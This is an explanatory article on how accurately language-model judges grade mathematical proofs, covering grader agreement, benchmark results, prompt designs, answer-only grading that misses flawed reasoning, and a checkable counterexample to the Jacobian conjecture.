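Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Most disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error. If each grader is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, then

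$$0.904=(1-p)^2+p^2,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 5%.

The models judged 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct. The table's last column covers a separate set of 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Judge | One verdict | Majority of five | Putnam, one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 70.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
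| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% | 78.3% |

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs about as well as people. The figures support this for high school competitions. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect judge would agree with 95% of them. GPT-5 agreed with 89.3%, which would mean an error rate of about 6%. But this calculation assumes that people and models make mistakes independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, both are less reliable than their agreement suggests.

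Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-4.1 reached 61.4% accuracy, below the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged those less accurately than any other model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own. Reading the whole proof doesn't help much if the judge accepts the same bad argument it wrote.

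### What better prompts recover

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., April 2026) compared two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models: GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) and Qwen3.5 (35B and 122B). The models judged human-graded proofs from three sets of olympiad problems. On the two sets graded from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The models saw no reference solution or marking scheme, which made the task closer to checking a new result.

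Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in consistency, the share of proofs that got the same verdict in three separate runs. Smaller models were up to 25% less consistent, and even the most consistent of them was well behind both leading models.

The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did so 13.3 points more often than the leading models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. At other times it invented the missing justification and didn't report the gap.

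One of the three prompts told the judge to check the proof strictly, step by step. With this prompt, every model rejected more correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working through steps may miss the overall structure that resolves an apparent problem. This supports whole-proof judging, although the step-by-step judge also saw the whole proof, and the prompt's strictness could also explain the drop.

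They then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. It found twelve that together let GPT-OSS-120B identify the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the best single prompt. One of the twelve asked the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs, which exploited the judge's habit of filling gaps. But these prompts also rejected many correct proofs, so a second search was run for a balanced combination. The result uses twelve calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

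On one of the sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt twelve times and merging all the instructions into one prompt both worked less well, so the gain came from making the judge look at the proof in different ways. Several of the specialised prompts tell the judge to list every claim or to check the conditions of every theorem the proof uses, which directs it to smaller units even though it reads the whole proof each time.

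### Right answers with wrong proofs

Grading proofs is expensive, so many benchmarks check only the final answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how much flawed reasoning this misses. Two models trained with rewards for correct answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solved 146 problems that have a final answer, and mathematics graduate students checked the reasoning.

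| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Half of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The most common faults across the whole collection were logical fallacies (60%) and guessing (34%), such as trying a few small numbers and assuming the pattern continues.

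The rate depends on the model and on how strict the graders are. In the Open Proof Corpus, where the grading allows small gaps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on final-answer problems fell by only 8% when a valid proof was required, while o3's fell by almost 30%. Their final-answer scores were similar, so those scores couldn't have revealed the difference.

Guo and colleagues also compared whole-solution judging with a method that uses a separate call for each step. The table gives F1 scores for detecting flawed solutions.

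| Judge | Whole solution | Whole solution, error types listed | Step by step, error types listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 53 | 67 | 74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63 | 77 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 83 | 83 |

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, nearly all the improvement came from telling the judge what kinds of error to look for. Checking steps separately helped the two weaker judges more, but each call still included the earlier and later steps, so the experiment didn't remove any context. Judges that reject too much also have an advantage under F1 scoring. On the 146 problems in the first table, a judge that rejected every solution would score 75, because 88 of the solutions had flawed reasoning.

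### Newer judges and the location of errors

For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the 48 resulting proofs and came within one point on 85%, for a weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

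These results look much worse than those from the Open Proof Corpus, but choosing among eight grades is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Taking the most common of 16 grades improved the score by only about 5% over a single grade. Ospanov and colleagues had set the models' randomness very low, so the 16 attempts were probably similar. Some models gained more from using the extra computation to argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by only 0.02.

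Also in October, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported results for newer models. The three columns use different proofs and measures, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Judge | IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy of verdicts | LeanPRM-Bench, every step labelled correctly | PRMBench, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 78% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 75% | 47% |
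| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 80% | 48% |

In one set of runs, these models and Claude Sonnet 5 all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 LeanPRM-Bench proofs, so a vote among them couldn't have corrected those cases. Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, though, because they come from Lean. On PRMBench, a small model trained by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did about as well as the three in the table, which suggests that the labels may limit scores there too.

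A judge can correctly reject a proof but misidentify the error. In the FaithSieve experiment, the direct judge rejected nearly all the wrong olympiad proofs but often named the wrong step. Most human-graded collections can't be used to detect this because they record only a grade. To test whether a judge rejected proofs for the right reason, Naik and colleagues first had to have another model, GPT-5 Mini, mark the errors, and they checked only 15 of its 140 annotations themselves.

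### Longer and more advanced proofs

Competition proofs are short. The solutions that Guo and colleagues studied had five steps on average and at most thirteen. A research paper can run to dozens of pages and rely on many other papers. Competition problems also have known solutions that a grader can consult.

LLM judges seem more lenient than experts when grading university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which draws on more than 1,000 hours of grading by PhD-level experts, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

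Humans have graded far fewer research-level proofs. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. A proof was accepted if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges passed it. One of the researchers then checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but even if one in five accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain only correct proofs about 11% of the time. GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged those ten proofs, and the check did not cover rejected proofs.

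Instructions for judging research often still require the judge to check premises. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares its method with a judge that reads a whole solution like a journal referee. The referee prompt lets the judge fill in routine steps, but requires it to report an error if it can't confirm every condition of a cited result. To follow this rule, the judge has to work out which outside results the proof relies on and what each one assumes, much as Sun's system does.

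### A counterexample that needs no grader

Some mathematical results are much easier to check than a proof. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use only polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant shows whether the map can be undone near a given point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

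In July 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample in three dimensions that they had found with the AI model Claude Fable:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only two facts need checking. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and

$$F\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right)=F\left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=\left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right).$$

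The map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm this by hand. At the second point, for example, the map's last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes more algebra but is still routine.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a typical map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish for the map to be a counterexample, so Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Others had posted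 Lean verifications on the day of the announcement.

Readers can accept this result without grading Fable's reasoning, because one example can disprove a general claim, just as one input can show that a program is wrong. The map would refute the conjecture even if every explanation of how it works contained an error. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. A proof there would have to cover every map, so someone would have to check the argument.

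### When a verdict is enough

A whole-proof verdict works well for choosing among several attempts, because the judge only has to rank a good proof above worse ones. When Ma and colleagues had their best judge pick one of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 if the expert grades had been used to choose. Verdicts can also be enough for comparing models on large sets of competition problems, provided people check a sample and the judge doesn't favour one model's mistakes.

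Accepting individual proofs this way is riskier, especially when few of them are correct. When all three of Grayzel's judges had to agree, they accepted about 78% of the correct proofs and 7% of the wrong ones. If only 50 of 1,000 attempts at hard problems were correct and these rates stayed the same, the judges would accept about 39 correct proofs and 65 wrong ones. Most of the accepted proofs would then be wrong.

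Someone then has to examine the accepted proofs, and a named step with its premises gives them something specific to check. Repairing a proof or explaining a mistake to a student requires the same information. It matters even more in a long paper where several theorems rest on different lemmas. If one lemma is false, the links between steps and their premises show which theorems depend on it, whereas a verdict of "incorrect" on the whole paper would cast doubt on all of them.
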